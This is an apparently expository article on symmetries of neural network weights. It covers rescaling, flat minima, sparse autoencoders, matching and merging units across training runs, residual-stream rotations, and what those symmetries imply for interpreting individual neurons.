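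At a minimum of the penalized loss, every ReLU unit must have incoming and outgoing weights of equal length, since otherwise rescaling would lower the penalty without changing the function. *PathProx* (2022) calls this the neural balance theorem. The incoming length includes the bias if weight decay applies to the biases, and *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) states that a version without the bias holds if it doesn't. In a linear layer, balance also constrains the dot products between units, which aren't free in a ReLU layer even without balance.

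In networks with one hidden layer, balance also makes penalizing the sum of squares equivalent to penalizing the sum of the products pq, which rescaling cannot reduce. In a linear model, a sum-of-squares penalty shrinks weights but rarely makes them exactly zero, because its pull weakens as a weight gets smaller. A penalty on pq pulls equally hard however small the unit is, so it can remove units entirely. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) gives this as the reason weight decay produces networks in which many units have zero weights.

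In theory, training moves the weights toward balance at a known rate. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study networks with one input, one hidden ReLU layer and one output in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*. Under gradient flow with weight decay λ, the difference between a unit's squared outgoing weight and the squared length of its incoming weights, bias included, shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt). With λ = 0.01, the difference halves about every 35 units of time, whatever the data.

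Xu and colleagues then follow each unit's direction and its product of lengths. In their main experiment, they trained a network with 200 hidden units on four data points. The units' directions were still widely scattered when the network had fit the data, but under weight decay they later gathered into tight groups. Units in the same group are near-duplicates, so weight decay introduces a new freedom even as it removes the freedom to rescale each unit. If two balanced duplicates have outgoing weights of the same sign, the function and the penalty depend only on the sum of their products of lengths, so neither determines how that sum is split between them.

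### Flat minima

The best-known dispute over scale concerns flatness. A minimum of the training loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Many researchers believed that networks at flat minima generalize better to new data, and experiments had shown such a correlation. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) pointed out that rescaling can make almost any minimum of a ReLU network arbitrarily sharp without changing the function the network computes.

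Suppose the example network has a single training example, (1, 1) with target 7, and the loss is half the squared error. The network fits this example exactly, so the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each of the six weights equals the sum of the squared first derivatives of the output. These first derivatives are (1, 1) and (2, 2) for the incoming weights and 3 and 2 for the outgoing weights, and their squares sum to 23. Dividing unit 1's incoming weights by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 10 changes the derivatives for its incoming weights to (10, 10) and raises the sum to about 212.

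Flatness can also be defined as the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays low. Dinh and colleagues show that every minimum is infinitely flat by this definition. They concluded that flatness means little until one specifies the parametrization, though they could not find the same problem for a version measured by perturbing the weights only in a random subspace.

Later researchers proposed adaptive sharpness, which perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. In the example, this means multiplying each derivative by its weight before squaring, which makes the sum 70 both before and after the rescaling. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested whether this change made sharpness a good predictor of generalization and found that it mostly didn't. Among 56 image transformers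 trained from scratch, the correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Sharpness correlated more closely with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalization. Adaptive sharpness also corrects only for rescaling, while attention heads allow more general changes of basis.

Dinh and colleagues identified a real flaw in sharpness measures, but fixing it did not make sharpness a reliable predictor of generalization. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) therefore treats scale invariance as necessary but not sufficient. Cheng and colleagues had more success by pairing sharpness with a measure of the network's size. In many settings, though not all, suitable pairs explained differences in generalization well, especially when the perturbations were fairly large. The plain length of the weight vector also worked well for networks trained by stochastic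 gradient descent with weight decay, even though rescaling changes it. Balance is a plausible explanation, because in a balanced network with one hidden layer the sum of squared weights is twice the sum of the scale-free products.

Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, instead defines flatness on a space where all rescaled and reordered copies of a network are a single point. Under several assumptions about the model and the data, a bound on this flatness gives a bound on the error on new data. One still has to choose how to measure distance in this space, so some arbitrariness remains. Estimation can also reintroduce some. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) proves that its measure is invariant, but reports that the estimate used in its experiments still changes somewhat under rescaling.

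### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoders used in interpretability research have the same scaling freedom. They approximate a model's activation vector x as a sum of a few learned directions. Hidden unit i computes fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), and the decoder adds up the vectors fᵢdᵢ. In the basic version, training minimizes the reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the activations fᵢ, so that most activations are zero on any given input.

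Dividing wᵢ and bᵢ by 10 and multiplying dᵢ by 10 leaves the reconstruction unchanged but cuts the unit's penalty to a tenth. Unless something prevents this, training could push the whole penalty toward zero while every unit kept firing on the same inputs. One solution is to fix the length of every dᵢ at one. Another is to penalize the unit's activation times the length of its decoder vector, fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, which rescaling doesn't change. Both give the same minimum loss, because rescaling each dᵢ to length one turns fᵢ into fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

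The convention affects how to read the activations. If every decoder vector has length 1, a unit with activation 4 makes a contribution of length 4. If the lengths can vary, a unit with activation 10 and decoder length 0.2 contributes only 2, so ranking units by raw activation would wrongly place it above the first unit.

A separate penalty on the squared decoder lengths also keeps the scales bounded, but it gives different units different scales. If μ is the strength of that penalty and m is the unit's average contribution, the terms that depend on the decoder length d are λm/d + μd², which is smallest when d³ = λm/(2μ). A unit with an eighth of the average contribution therefore has half the decoder length, so it needs an activation twice as large to make the same contribution.

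Some sparse autoencoders keep only the k largest activations on each input instead of penalizing activations. Rescaling a single unit can then change which activations are kept, and therefore change the reconstruction. Only a common scale for all the units can still be chosen freely.

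## Matching units between two trained networks

The right way to match the units of two networks depends on the layer's symmetry group. With ReLU, the symmetries are usually only reordering and positive scaling, so the right comparison matches units one to one and ignores scale. Any invertible matrix is a symmetry of a linear stage, so there the right comparison fits a linear map, or a rotation if both networks are balanced.

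### A matching procedure

We can match two ReLU layers by running both networks on the same inputs and recording every unit's activations. Subtracting each unit's mean and dividing by its standard deviation removes the arbitrary scale. The average product of two units' normalized activations is their correlation, which is 1 if one unit is a positive multiple of the other. We then choose the one-to-one pairing with the largest total correlation. This is an assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves efficiently, as *Model Merging* (2026) describes. For tanh units, whose signs are arbitrary, we use the absolute value of the correlation.

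Suppose two layers of three ReLU units have these activations on four inputs:

| Unit | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The correlations are:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.96 | 0.78 | −0.79 |
| A2 | 0.82 | 0.00 | −0.67 |
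| A3 | −0.82 | −0.47 | 1.00 |

A3 and B3 match perfectly, since B3 is always twice A3. The next-highest correlation is between A1 and B1, but pairing them leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.96. The best assignment pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 2.59. The best assignment can therefore separate two units that are each other's closest match, so it helps to also look at each unit's closest match.

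### Too small a group, or too large

One-to-one matching can make equivalent linear stages look different. Suppose a linear stage has two units that compute x₁ and x₂, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees gives units that compute (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, and the next layer can undo the rotation exactly. But even the best matching gives pairs with a correlation of only 0.71.

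Fitting a general linear map to ReLU layers has the opposite problem. In the three-unit example, B1 = (4A1 + 2A2)/7, B2 = (12A1 − 8A2)/7 and B3 = 2A3 on all four inputs, so a linear regression would predict the second layer perfectly, although only B3 is a rescaled copy of a unit in the first. When there are no more inputs than units, a regression can fit almost any layer.

Procrustes distance measures how far apart two layers' activations remain after the best allowed transformation of one set. Let X and Y contain the two layers' centered activations, with one row per input and one column per unit. The orthogonal Procrustes distance is the smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖ over all rotations and reflections Q, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If YᵀX has the singular value decomposition USVᵀ, the best Q is UVᵀ.

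Godfrey and colleagues adapt this measure to ReLU by dividing each column by its length and allowing only permutations. For d units with centered activations, the squared distance δ² is then 2d minus twice the total correlation, so the best permutation is the assignment found above. Their similarity score is 1 − δ/(2√d), which gives 0.74 for the three-unit example.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the layers' representational similarity matrices, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which contain the inner products between hidden vectors and don't change under rotation. In its simplest form,

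CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖),

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds the results.

CKA doesn't match the symmetries of a ReLU layer. Rescaling a single unit changes the score even though it is a symmetry of the layer, while rotations leave the score unchanged even though they generally aren't symmetries. For example, if a layer has two uncorrelated units with equal variance, multiplying one unit's activations by 10 lowers the layer's CKA with its original version from 1 to 0.71, even if the unit's outgoing weights are divided by 10 to compensate. Normalizing each unit first removes the effect of rescaling, but rotating the normalized activations still doesn't change the score. Godfrey and colleagues therefore tried a variant that normalizes the units and replaces each inner product, a sum over units, with the largest single term. Like ordinary CKA, this variant gave high similarity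 scores for early layers across training runs, but its scores for later layers were lower.

### Do the same units recur between training runs?

In an early test, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (*Convergent Learning*, 2015) trained four image classifiers based on AlexNet, a convolutional network, from different random initializations. All four had accuracies between 58.6% and 58.9% on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They then matched channels between networks by their correlations on the validation images.

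Some units had nearly perfect counterparts in another network, but many had none. In the first layer, 17% of units had no match with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth. Correlation can miss nonlinear relationships, so the researchers repeated the matching with mutual information, which can detect them, and got similar results.

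Li and colleagues also asked whether a change of basis could explain the unmatched units. They trained a linear map to predict one network's units from another's, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 units predicted each unit almost as well as all 256 did. This suggests that small groups of units cover similar subspaces in different runs but divide them up differently. One network might use six units for faces where another uses five, which leaves one unit without a partner. In the third to fifth layers, even linear maps without the penalty predicted poorly, and the researchers did not fully understand why.

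Unlike correlations, stitching shows whether a mismatch between units affects accuracy. A stitching experiment sends one network's hidden activations through a trainable matrix into the later layers of another network, and trains only that matrix. The stitching penalty is how far the combined network's accuracy falls below the average accuracy of the two original networks. If the original networks differ only by reordering and positive rescaling of their hidden units, a matrix that reorders and rescales the activations avoids any penalty.

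Godfrey and colleagues stitched 32 pairs of small convolutional networks with an average accuracy of 91.3% on CIFAR-10. With an unrestricted linear map plus a bias, the stitched networks were nearly as accurate as the originals. With only reordering and positive rescaling, they lost less than about 10 percentage points at every layer but one. Low-rank matrices did significantly worse, although even a rank-one matrix has more free parameters (2n − 1 for n channels, compared with n scales). Reordering and rescaling therefore account for much, but not all, of the difference between runs. The search for permutations was approximate, so the smallest achievable accuracy loss may be lower than the one measured.

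The Procrustes scores for such networks also fell well short of 1. At one early layer, the average was 0.62 with the ReLU group and 0.77 with rotations. At a deeper layer, the scores were 0.44 and 0.51. Godfrey and colleagues expected rotations to score higher than the ReLU group, since rotations include every permutation.

### Matching weights to merge networks

Matching also makes it possible to merge networks by averaging their weights. Without it, averaging can fail even for two copies of the same network. If we average the example ReLU network with a copy whose units are swapped, both units get incoming weights (2, ½) and outgoing weight 1.5. The outputs at (1, 1) and (1, −1) change from 7 and 8 to 7.5 and 4.5.

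In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) match units by their weights, without using data. For one hidden layer, the similarity of two units is the dot product of their incoming weights plus that of their outgoing weights, and an assignment algorithm finds the best pairing. In a deeper network, reordering one layer also reorders the incoming weights of the next, and finding the best order for all layers together is NP-hard. The method instead updates one layer at a time, with the others fixed, until the orders stop changing. This usually takes seconds to a few minutes.

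Ainsworth and colleagues measured success by the loss barrier, which is the highest loss on the straight line between the two sets of weights minus the average loss at its ends. After matching, the barrier disappeared for simple networks trained on handwritten digits and for sufficiently wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it fell by 67%. Barriers remained between narrower CIFAR-10 networks and between networks early in training. They also constructed solutions that have a barrier between them under every permutation, so the absence of barriers must depend partly on which solutions training finds.

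Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) found in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* that two networks without a barrier between them need not have the same units. They trained residual networks of up to 32 times the standard width. The barrier after matching fell as width increased, but the average correlation between matched units stayed nearly constant. The barrier without matching also fell, as did the harm from averaging a trained network with a random one. Wide networks thus seem to tolerate averaging partly because they are robust to noise.

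Brown and colleagues also found that, except at the narrowest widths, matched units were more highly correlated between two untrained networks than between two trained ones. The correlation between matched units is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. Weight matching may help by aligning the dominant singular vectors of the weight matrices rather than by finding identical units, according to an analysis cited in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026).

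Transformers need more than permutations. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, choose a transformation for each part of the network:

- The residual stream gets one rotation, shared by all layers, which they find by solving a Procrustes problem on the weights.
- Each feed-forward layer gets its own permutation.
- They match attention heads by their query–key and value–output products, which don't depend on the basis inside a head.

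Training can then refine these transformations to lower the loss of the averaged network. This approach has produced paths with low or zero barriers between separately trained vision transformers and between separately trained GPT-2 language models.

In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) train transformations for both networks instead of one. They report barriers near zero for language models with 160 million parameters and small barriers for models with billions. A large vision transformer kept more than 69% accuracy on ImageNet along the whole path.

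The transformations preserve each network's function, so these results show paths of nearly constant loss between equivalent versions of the two networks. But the transformations were trained to give low loss, so the results are weaker evidence that individual units correspond.

### Making training runs agree on the order

Ordinary random initialization treats all the units in a layer alike, so which unit learns which feature varies between training runs. Fixing some weights at the same constants in every run gives each unit a distinct starting point, and can make the runs agree without matching. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why this doesn't always work. It uses "neuron identifiability" to mean that the same unit learns the same feature in every run, which differs from a network's function determining its weights.

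Suppose a layer receives inputs of the form (s, εs, t, εt), where unit 1 can use only the first and last entries and unit 2 only the middle two. Unit 1 needs a weight of 1 to read s and 1/ε to read t, while unit 2 needs 1/ε for s and 1 for t. If ε = 0.1, swapping their roles requires weights ten times as large, so training that favors small weights will usually assign s to unit 1 and t to unit 2. If ε = 1, both assignments require weights of the same size, so the units are interchangeable on these inputs even though the architecture connects them to different entries.

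Bürgin and colleagues prove a general version for layers whose fixed weights are much larger than their trained weights. Swapping two units then increases the squared weight norm by an amount roughly proportional to the squared distance between their fixed weights, counting only directions in which the inputs vary. This probably explains why fixing only the biases doesn't work well. Each unit then differs from the others by a single fixed number, so a wide layer has many nearly interchangeable units. Large fixed weights also limit what the layer can learn.

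Units also match better when two networks share trained layers. Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of one trained network into another, froze them, and trained the rest from a new random initialization. The correlations between matched units in the later blocks rose significantly.

### Do residual streams differ by a random rotation?

A transformer's residual stream can rotate without changing the function the network computes, so separate runs might use unrelated coordinates. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports that they do, and that the rotations between them are indistinguishable from uniformly random ones. The main experiment used nine runs of Pythia-70m, a small language model whose residual stream has 512 coordinates. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one run and applied it to the others. From the third layer on, its reconstructions were worse on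 average than predicting the mean activation. After a Procrustes rotation, the autoencoder captured between 85% and 99% of the variance.

The experiment is good evidence for aligning residual streams before comparing them, but weaker evidence that the rotation is random. One test measured how far each fitted rotation R was from the identity matrix I. The average of ‖R − I‖ was 31.99, close to the 32.00 expected for a random rotation. But ‖R − I‖² equals 1,024 minus twice the sum of R's diagonal entries, so any reordering that moves every coordinate also gives exactly 32.

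In another test, R's eigenvalues were spread as evenly as those of random rotations, but so are those of a reordering that moves all 512 coordinates in a single cycle. McCann separately rules out a simple reordering, since the closest one was only about 7% nearer to R than the identity was. Other kinds of structure remain possible. Noise could also make R look random, because Procrustes fits a rotation even in directions where the activations hardly vary.

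The recovered reconstructions are also weaker evidence of matching units than they seem. In a toy transformer that McCann studied, the autoencoder captured 98% to 99% of the variance of the other runs' rotated activations, but it also captured 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. Most of the recovery could therefore come from aligning the covariances. A stricter test is whether an autoencoder unit responds to the same tokens in both runs. In Pythia, the average correlation between those responses was below 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer.

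One of McCann's results is hard to explain if the runs differed by a random rotation. Before any rotation was applied, autoencoders trained separately on each run had similar decoder vectors, with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 between best matches. A random rotation between the runs should also separate their decoder vectors, and the best match among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions would typically have a cosine below 0.2. The similarity could be an artifact, for example if the autoencoders started from the same random weights and their decoders changed little in training.

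McCann fits a separate rotation at each layer, whereas a weight symmetry of the residual stream would need the same rotation at every layer. De Varda and colleagues found that models' own axes match slightly better than randomly rotated ones, which suggests that the coordinates of different models are at least weakly related.

### Why imperfect matches don't refute the uniqueness theorems

The uniqueness theorems apply to networks that compute exactly the same function, which separately trained networks do not. Even networks with equal accuracy can make very different predictions. If two networks are each right on 58.7% of images, like those of Li and colleagues, one could be right and the other wrong on up to about 83% of the images. If two networks meet a theorem's conditions but their units don't match, their functions must differ on some input.

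That difference can be small. In three of four comparisons, additional runs of McCann's toy transformer met a strict standard for output accuracy. But a search over reorderings, rescalings and rotations failed to bring their weights close to those of the first run. The search may have missed a better alignment. Some of the remaining difference in weights came from attention heads that barely affect the output, so training did little to make their weights match across runs.

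To check a matching method on its own, one can apply it to a trained network and a copy whose units have been reordered and rescaled. The method should match every unit whose activation varies to a unit in the copy with a correlation of 1.

### How much can the hidden layer vary if the function is fixed?

When two separately trained networks differ, it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from their functions and how much from different ways of computing the same function. Theiss and colleagues isolate the second source by holding the function fixed. For networks with one hidden layer, they show that a broad class of symmetries changes the hidden activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling units, or by reversing these steps.

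For example, we can add a third unit with an outgoing weight of zero to the example ReLU network. The output doesn't change, but the similarity between the hidden vectors for two inputs does:

| Third unit's incoming weights | Hidden vector at (1, 1) | Hidden vector at (1, −1) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No third unit | (3, 2) | (0, 4) | 0.55 |
| (10, 0) | (3, 2, 10) | (0, 4, 10) | 0.94 |
| (0, 10) | (3, 2, 10) | (0, 4, 0) | 0.19 |

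Theiss and colleagues correlate a network's similarities between inputs with a fixed reference pattern, such as one measured in a brain. For ReLU, the range of possible correlations grows with the network's width, up to limits that don't depend on the function the network computes. If the number of test inputs is at most one more than the number of input dimensions, as is common with images, the limits are almost always −1 and 1. With 100 such images, 4,949 units beyond the minimum are enough to bring the correlation arbitrarily close to either limit. A high similarity score therefore doesn't by itself show that two systems compute similar functions.

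Matching units is more robust to these changes. Theiss and colleagues prove that in each of these equivalent ReLU networks, every activation boundary the function needs still has at least one unit, though that unit may be flipped. In tanh networks, such as the redundant ones Farrugia-Roberts studied, the needed units themselves remain, up to sign. One can therefore look for each unit of a small network in a wider one and ignore the extra units. With ReLU, comparing boundaries as well as activations finds the flipped units.

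Choosing the version with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases can make the similarities unique. This choice removes units that don't affect the output, since they only add to the sum. Each remaining boundary then contributes in proportion to the length of its incoming weights (bias included) times the length of its outgoing weights, summed over any duplicates. The only choice left is how to divide each boundary's contribution between units that are active on opposite sides of it.

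For ReLU, Theiss and colleagues prove that this division is unique under two conditions. First, the needed boundaries must be able to produce the whole function without extra units for a leftover linear part. Second, the products of outgoing and incoming weights for different boundaries must be linearly independent. In the example network these products are (1, 2) and (6, −2), so both conditions hold. Every minimum-norm version therefore has a cosine of 0.62 between the two hidden vectors, however wide the network is. The six two-unit XOR networks that Theiss and colleagues studied also meet the conditions. The theorem applies only at the exact minimum, which a network trained with weight decay may not reach.

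## What each symmetry group lets one claim about a unit

A claim about a hidden unit describes the network's function only if it stays true under every change in the layer's symmetry group. If a change moves the unit to another position, the claim applies to the unit in its new position. For a ReLU unit, "this unit fires on these inputs" meets this condition, since neither reordering nor positive scaling changes when a unit fires. In a linear stage, almost no claim about a single coordinate meets it.

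| Free changes | Typical layer | Fixed | Convention | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix, GL(h) | Linear stage | Product of the two weight matrices | Axes, lengths, angles | "A linear readout can recover X from this bottleneck" | "Coordinate 5 of this bottleneck detects X" |
| Rotations and reflections | Balanced linear stage, radial activation | Lengths and angles as well | Axes | "These two inputs give nearly parallel hidden vectors" | "Only three coordinates are active on this input" |
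| Order and positive scale | ReLU | Each unit's boundary and active side | Order, scale | "This unit fires on these inputs" | "This unit is more active than that one" |
| Order and sign | tanh | Size of each activation | Order, sign | "This unit is close to zero on these inputs" | "This unit is positive on pictures of dogs" |
| Order alone | GELU | Each unit's activation | Order | "This unit outputs 2.3 on this input" | "Unit 17 here corresponds to unit 17 in that network" |

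The table assumes that the weights have no freedom beyond the group. Exceptions such as always-active ReLU units belong in the first row.

A claim that a symmetry group doesn't allow can still be true of the stored weights. For example, some coordinates of a transformer's residual stream take extreme values, but a model can perform as well without them. Elhage and colleagues trained transformers with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers that read from and write to it. These models performed as well as ordinary ones, and the extreme values disappeared from the stream.

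A unit's importance, measured by its contribution to the output, doesn't change under rescaling but can change under mixing. In the example network without an activation function, the contributions at (1, 1) are 3 and 4. After adding unit 2 to unit 1, they are 5 and 2. The total is still 7, but the ranking is reversed. Kim points out that Taylor scores, which multiply a quantity by its gradient, have the same limitation. Gradients with respect to the network's input avoid it because they depend only on the function the network computes.

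Describing the whole stage is one way to stay within the first row. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) characterizes attention heads by their query-key products, which no change of basis inside a head can alter. To describe one direction, we need an outside reference that identifies it, such as the weights of a particular output.

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) discusses whitening, which multiplies hidden vectors by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is their covariance matrix. After whitening, the dot product of two hidden vectors u and v is uᵀΣ⁻¹v. A change of basis g turns u into gu, v into gv and Σ into gΣgᵀ, which leaves this dot product unchanged. Angles between whitened vectors therefore depend on the data but not on the basis. Whitening doesn't determine the axes, because the whitened vectors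 of two copies of a network that start in different bases can still differ by a rotation.

### From symmetry to interpretation

Researchers tested whether single units are special before anyone connected the question to symmetry groups. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared two hypotheses. The first is that interpretable concepts lie along most directions, so a single unit is no more interpretable than a random mixture of units. The second is that training finds a special basis in which concepts line up with units.

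"Network Dissection: Quantifying Interpretability of Deep Visual Representations" scored units against images in which people had labeled the regions showing each of about 1,200 visual concepts. For each unit, it marked the regions where the unit's activation was in its top 0.5%. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap between the marked and labeled regions was more than 4% of their combined area. Applying a random rotation to the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%. A later layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the rotated activations are just as useful for classification.

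Godfrey and colleagues suggest that symmetry explains this result. The ReLU group singles out the neuron axes, which may justify studying single neurons. If so, the neuron basis should lose its advantage in a layer without an activation function.

They tested this prediction on three ImageNet classifiers. The first was an ordinary ResNet-50, whose residual blocks each add a branch to their input and then apply ReLU. The second was a ResNet-50 that they trained without this final ReLU, which reached 76.1% accuracy. The third was ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design that also has no activation function at that point. They gradually rotated the block outputs away from the neuron basis and counted interpretable units using the method of Bau and colleagues.

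The share of interpretable units fell with rotation in the ordinary ResNet-50, stayed constant in the modified one and rose in ConvNeXt. The modified ResNet-50 provides the best evidence, since ConvNeXt differs from the ordinary network in many other ways, but the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the ordinary network came with pretrained weights and the modified one had its own training run. Both networks without the final ReLU also had far fewer concept detectors in any basis, so rotation could remove fewer of them.

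The rise in ConvNeXt is harder to explain. If the axes were arbitrary, rotation should make no difference on average. The optimizer is one possible reason. The standard recipe for ConvNeXt uses AdamW, whose steps depend on the stored axes, while Godfrey and colleagues trained their modified ResNet-50 with stochastic gradient descent.

They also found that interpretability tended to rise with rotation in a convolutional layer inside the residual blocks. This counts against the argument if a ReLU directly follows that layer, as one does after two of the three convolutions in each ResNet-50 block.

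The scoring method can't label a unit with a concept that is missing from the labeled images, and it uses only the unit's strongest activations. Human raters in the original study accepted its labels for 71% of the units they considered interpretable in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, but only 37% of those in the first.

The argument also has a gap, because a symmetry group either contains a rotation or doesn't, while an activation function's effect on training could be weak or strong. Leaky ReLU with a negative slope of 0.99 is almost linear, yet it has the same group as ReLU. When Godfrey and colleagues varied this slope in a stitching experiment, the penalties stayed similar until the slope reached exactly 1, where the layer becomes linear. Repeating the interpretability experiment with different slopes would test whether the group or the strength of the nonlinearity matters.

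Brown and colleagues provide separate evidence that a ReLU layer needs a suitable basis. They took a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, rotated the inputs to the first layer's ReLUs, froze that layer and retrained the rest. They repeated this for each later layer in turn. The error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had kept random, untrained weights.

Matching experiments have shown that separate training runs don't learn the same set of units, but the neuron axes still agree better than chance. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared ResNet-20 networks trained from different random seeds. Their units matched significantly better in the neuron basis than in a randomly rotated one, and the match got steadily worse as the rotation increased.

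### A fixed axis can carry several meanings

A unit may respond to several unrelated features even if the network's function determines the unit's axis. Suppose two ReLU units represent three features, only one of which is present at a time. Feature A produces the activations (1, 0), feature B produces (0, 1) and feature C produces (1, 1). The next layer can tell them apart with ReLU(h₁ − h₂), ReLU(h₂ − h₁) and ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1). Unit 1 fires on both A and C, so it has no single meaning, even though the symmetries of a ReLU layer can only reorder and rescale its units.

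*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features a layer can store can grow exponentially with its number of neurons, even if the features must be both stored and read linearly.

Recent results suggest that real neurons come closer to having single meanings than many researchers expected. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. They kept a small set of hidden values, replaced all the others with their averages, and measured how much of the model's preference remained. They needed about 100 times fewer values when they used the activations inside the feed-forward layers than when they used the outputs that those layers write to the residual stream.

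The outputs are a linear function of the activations, so they contain no information that the activations lack. Arora and colleagues suggest that the activations work better because the activation function privileges their axes. That is plausible, but each layer also has 3.5 times as many activations as outputs, so the search has more candidates among the activations.

With a better method for choosing neurons, about 200 were enough to reproduce the preference almost completely. In another experiment, the model answered questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Changing the strength of one neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

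The feed-forward layers in Llama are gated, so their symmetries differ from those in the table. Each unit computes SiLU(w·x) × (u·x), where w and u are its two sets of incoming weights. Multiplying u by any nonzero number and dividing the outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. The sign and scale of a unit's activation are therefore arbitrary, and a claim that the unit is "positive" on some input is meaningful only if the signs of its outgoing weights are also given.

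Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) used transcoders to study gated layers in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. A transcoder is a wide layer trained to imitate a feed-forward layer while using only a few of its units, called features, at a time. Its features can point in any direction, yet many of them closely matched single neurons. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these neuron-matching features accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations. When the researchers trained a second transcoder from a different random start, most of the features that reappeared also matched neurons, except in the widest transcoders.

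This is roughly what the uniqueness theorems suggest, since a layer that imitates another is likely to reproduce its units. But it doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning. An automated measure rated how distinctive each unit's activating examples were. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features at their highest activations, but noticeably worse over their full range. In Gemma 3 4B, the Russian word for "red" activated three neurons that each had several meanings. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons represented the color more cleanly.

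The matching also has a scale problem. Shabalin and Piotrowski compare a feature's incoming weights with u + w and u − w. Doubling u and halving the outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged, but u + w becomes 2u + w, which points in a different direction. The number of features that count as neurons therefore depends partly on the arbitrary scale of u after training.

### A free basis can contain meaningful directions

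In a linear stage, a change of basis g turns a hidden vector z into gz and a readout's weights v into vg⁻¹, so the value of the readout stays the same:

(vg⁻¹)(gz) = vz.

In the example network without an activation function, the hidden vector for input (1, 1) is (3, 2) and the outgoing weights are (1, 2), so the output is 3 + 4 = 7. Adding unit 2 to unit 1 changes these to (5, 2) and (1, 1), and the output is still 5 + 2 = 7. Interventions also have the same effect in both bases. Adding (0, 1) to the original hidden vector raises the output by 2. In the new basis that direction is (1, 1), and adding it also raises the output by 2. The effect of moving in this direction is therefore a fact about the linear stage, even though the direction's coordinates are arbitrary.

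A dot product between two hidden vectors can change with the basis. For the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), it is 5 in the original basis and 23 in the new one.

A language model's last step scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of a vector for the context and a vector for the word. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the next-word probabilities stay the same if we change the basis of the context vectors and make the compensating change to the word vectors. Subtracting the same vector from every word vector also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it shifts all the scores for a given context by the same amount.

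Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, use linear readouts to explain why simple probes find so much in transformers. If a linear map can read a property in every context, the same weighted sum of the hidden vector's entries must carry it in all of them. Much of this follows directly from the definition of linear readability, but one of their experiments illustrates the condition. They trained a small transformer on modular division with a nonlinear readout instead of the usual linear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe of the same hidden vectors reached only about 20%. In some other runs, the model did arrange the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded.

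They also propose that a word supplies the direction for its own concept. In Llama 3 8B, the vector for a word such as "France" resembled descriptions of France more than descriptions of other countries in 91.5% of attention heads. This comparison uses angles between hidden vectors, and angles require a fixed measure of length. If we take a head's output before its output matrix, where any invertible change of basis preserves the model's function, such a change could alter the percentage.

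### Coordinate-free interpretability

Some researchers propose coordinate-free interpretability, in which methods should give the same answer whatever coordinates we use to describe a layer. The proposal allows every reversible change of coordinates, including nonlinear ones, as long as the next step of the computation undoes it. For example, we could describe the hidden vector (3, 2) by its length, 3.61, and its angle, 33.7°. Under this proposal, the neuron axes of a ReLU layer are as much a convention as those of a linear stage.

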